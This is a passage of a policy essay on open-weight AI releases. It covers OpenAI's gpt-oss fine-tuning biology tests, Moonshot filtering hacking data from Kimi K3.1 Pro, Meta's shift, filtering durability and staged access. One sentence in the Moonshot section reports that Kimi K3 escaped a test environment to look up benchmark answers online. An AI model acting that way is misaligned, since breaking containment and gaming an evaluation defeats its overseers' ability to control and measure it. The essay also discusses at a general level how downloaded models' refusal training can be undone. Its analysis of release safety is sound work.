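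OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the tests had to answer: whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

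OpenAI's internal safety group answered no to the first question. The retrained model was weaker overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. The biology results were closer than that summary suggests:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
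| Finding mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but didn't substantially advance it. They probably overstated the addition, because they compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with other models they hadn't retrained. When they used the ordinary version of gpt-oss, another open model did about as well on most tests.

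Wallace and colleagues write that because they could do so little after release, they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much the model added to existing technology. Critics of the irreversibility argument usually raise this marginal risk as an objection, but OpenAI treated irreversibility as a reason to measure marginal risk carefully. Irreversibility is an equally good reason for a stricter limit on absolute risk, since a developer who can't correct a mistake needs a wider margin of safety. OpenAI checked both kinds of risk, but against the same High threshold it applies to closed models.

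OpenAI never had to decide whether to release an open model above that threshold. It had recently treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and released it anyway, as a service it could monitor. If gpt-oss had reached the same level, OpenAI's decision on whether to publish it would have shown much more clearly how seriously the company took its own warning.

OpenAI also had reasons to release an open model that were unrelated to test results. Willison quotes Altman as saying in January 2025 that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights and needed a different strategy. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, adds that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. An open model weaker than its paid ones would improve OpenAI's reputation with developers without giving away its best product.

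Safety was not the only cause of delay. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June because its researchers had found "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). Outsiders can't tell whether the July postponement also gave engineers time to improve the product. But Altman and Clark do seem to have taken irreversibility seriously, because they raised it when nobody was forcing them to explain a short delay.

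### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot changed the model itself. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers had found in July 2026 that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to attack computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In August K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

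While training K3's successor, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security-related text in the training data and security tasks among the practice exercises (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test that gave a model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

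The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The company published a model far better at hacking than the one that had worried government testers three months earlier.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than making the model safe. The company added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a marginal-risk rule with a moving baseline. A developer who follows it can keep publishing models that are better at hacking, as long as closed models improve faster. The rule also makes no distinction between hacking ability in a closed model, which its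 company can monitor, and the same ability in published weights, which nobody can monitor.

The removal may have mattered more among open models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten but the published version didn't. So on this one measure, filtering kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best open model for hacking.

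Moonshot had other reasons to look cautious. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and the president's science adviser had accused it of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. A week before the launch, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. The proposal came too late to explain the filtering, since Moonshot had to remove the data before training the final model, but the company may have known that rules were coming.

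The company also seems to have given up little by making the change. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. We can't tell from this case what Moonshot would have done if removing hacking skills had made the model noticeably worse at programming.

### Meta becomes more selective

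Meta published the Llama models and was for years the best-known corporate advocate of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The 2025 statement was less of a reversal than it sounded, because Zuckerberg had said in April 2024 that Meta might stop publishing if a model's abilities changed in a way that made publication irresponsible. The 2025 statement set no threshold, so nobody could use it to predict which models Meta would withhold.

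Zuckerberg gave investors other reasons on the day he published the statement. He said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety, but a company that expected to lose money by publishing its best models would have had reason to become more selective even without safety concerns.

Meta also gave outsiders little evidence about how it judged safety. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta had published its latest Llama models that spring without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit the company to disclosing one. In 2026 Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Its shift is therefore weak evidence that the irreversibility argument works. It shows that a company can give safety as a reason for keeping models closed just as closed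 models start to suit its commercial interests.

### Why developers modify models instead of withholding them

None of these companies clearly withheld a finished model permanently because its release could not be undone. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. It also spent more time testing gpt-oss, partly because the release would be irreversible. Irreversibility may have influenced Moonshot's decision to filter too, although the company's stated rule was about relative capability.

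The public record probably understates how often the argument succeeds. A company that decides not to publish a model has no need to announce the decision, as when Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly held models back after GPT-2. Researchers who study announced releases will mostly find models whose developers decided to go ahead.

Still, developers have good reason to prefer modification, which gives up much less than waiting. In the earlier example, suppose a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous model. With H = 1000, p = 0.02, b = 10 and a perfect test, waiting a year prevents an expected harm of 2 but gives up benefits of 10.2, so it is worse than publishing by 8.2. Now suppose the developer could filter the training data and publish without waiting, and that filtering halves the chance of harm from this model but reduces its benefits by 0.5. Filtering prevents an expected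 harm of 1 (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1000), so it is better than publishing an unfiltered model by 0.5.

A developer convinced that competitors will publish can reject a delay but still accept a filter, or tests it can run while finishing the product. This may be why advocates get further when they ask for specific precautions than when they ask for general restraint.

A company that has taken an inexpensive precaution, such as filtering its data, might feel it has done enough and use that as an excuse not to wait. If H were 100,000 instead of 1000, the same filter would leave an expected harm of 100 that waiting could have prevented, so waiting would be much better despite the rival.

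### Tests and the burden of proof

Casper and colleagues consider tests of deliberately altered models necessary for judging the real risk of an open release. OpenAI's study is the most detailed such test, but its result depended on the attacker the researchers imagined. An attacker with more resources might have got more out of the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run any tests. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial, so they can't choose a flattering method after seeing the data. A developer that had committed to such a description couldn't dismiss a worrying result by deciding that the attacker was unrealistic.

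Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for triggering precautions with open models than with closed ones, because publishers can't monitor or restrict how open models are used. They distinguish "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions, from "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes. Whether a model approaches a line depends on its abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope.

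Treating irreversibility as a reason for a wider safety margin on open models gives a technical audience something to work with, because developers can ask how wide the margin should be and test whether a model falls within it. However, Tse and colleagues say that risk thresholds specific to open models don't yet exist.

Critics doubt that tests can justify the confidence these rules require. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He didn't expect any amount of investment to change that soon. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

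If Krueger is right, the burden of proof matters more than the choice of tests. *Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. If developers can't produce such evidence for very capable models, that rule becomes a ban on releasing them openly, although *Beyond the Binary* presents it as a middle way. A rule that blocks a model only after tests show it is dangerous avoids such a ban, but it allows the release of models whose dangers the tests miss.

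People who disagree about openness can therefore endorse "tests before release" and mean nearly opposite policies by it. The milder rule is likely to win more support from open-weight developers because it requires evidence against a particular model. Whether it would protect people depends on the detection rate (d in the worked example). The two rules would usually lead to the same decision for a model far from any threshold, as gpt-oss appeared to be.

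### How long filtering lasts

Researchers have become interested in filtering dangerous material out of training data because they can't easily make a model forget what it has learned. People who download a model can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, but if it never learned the dangerous material, they have to teach the model that material themselves.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the studies available by early 2026 and found that the results depended heavily on what developers filtered. The table adds the two releases described above.

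| Material filtered | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole fields of science or engineering | More durable protection against later retraining |
| Narrower scientific topics | Little durable protection |
| Toxic text and compliance with harmful requests | Little durable protection |
| Some of the biology data for gpt-oss, cut by about half | No substantial effect even before release |
| Hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro | A fall from 90.5% to 81.0% before release |

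The gpt-oss result comes from a comparison with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology data. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The model had lost so little that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data, which Wallace and colleagues saw as a consolation. OpenAI had also thinned out much of the biology data rather than removing it all, so the result is weak evidence about stricter filters.

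Moonshot's comparison shows the effect of filtering at the time of release, but not how much of the lost ability would return if somebody trained the model further. Hacking is also a hard case for filtering, since the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities.

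Even the more successful studies offer no guarantee of permanent protection. According to Casper and colleagues, people can undo any safeguard with enough additional training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so slow and expensive. That could stop an amateur but only delay a government. A filtered model can also use hazardous information that somebody gives it, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

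Filtering has drawbacks too. One method that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025 needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Automatic filters make more mistakes in some languages and contexts than in others. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until after months of training, and then have to choose between starting again and publishing the model anyway. Larger models may need stricter filters, because they can learn more from fewer examples or work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text.

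### Staged access and tiers

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues favour this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change the safeguards or the release plan.

Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. It opened the hosted version on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face. But twelve days is a short time to look for misuse, and the company had announced the deadline in advance. Staging has option value only if what happens in the first stage could change the second. A developer could show that this is the case by publishing, before the hosted launch, a list of findings that would delay the weights.

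During a hosted stage, the company sees what customers ask for, but not what strangers would do with a copy after removing the safeguards. It could learn somewhat more by letting selected researchers retrain the model through its service, since researchers have used such retraining services to expose weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

Tiered proposals combine these conditions and make them depend on capability. *Beyond the Binary* objects to treating all open models alike, noting that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. Developers could release other models as before. This removes one of the main objections of open-source developers, who fear that rules written for a few huge models will be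 applied to thousands of small ones.

The limit also makes the cost easier to defend. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions, and a company that wants to repeat it needs similar resources. A university group couldn't afford that, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions on training probably can. Size is only a rough guide to danger, though, and a small model trained on specialised biological data might need closer examination than a large chatbot. A sensible tier would depend on what a model can do, which means testing at least some smaller models too.

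### Developers who don't take part

All these conditions are voluntary unless a government imposes them. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages individual developers from holding back. Amodei calls for mandatory testing to close this gap, but a national law would bind only companies within its jurisdiction.

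If Moonshot's own scores are right, someone who wants an open model for hacking and finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's instead. Filtering one model then protects people only from attackers who happen to choose that model, or whose task Kimi could have solved without the filtering but DeepSeek's model can't.

Outsiders also need a way to tell which developers are taking part. OpenAI and Moonshot both evaluated much of their own work, and Moonshot's hacking test is private. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered version. This would show whether a company had removed a dangerous ability or only reduced it. The company would also have to train a second version. That may be affordable if the filter applies only to the last stages of training, but it would roughly double the training cost if the filter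 applied from the start.
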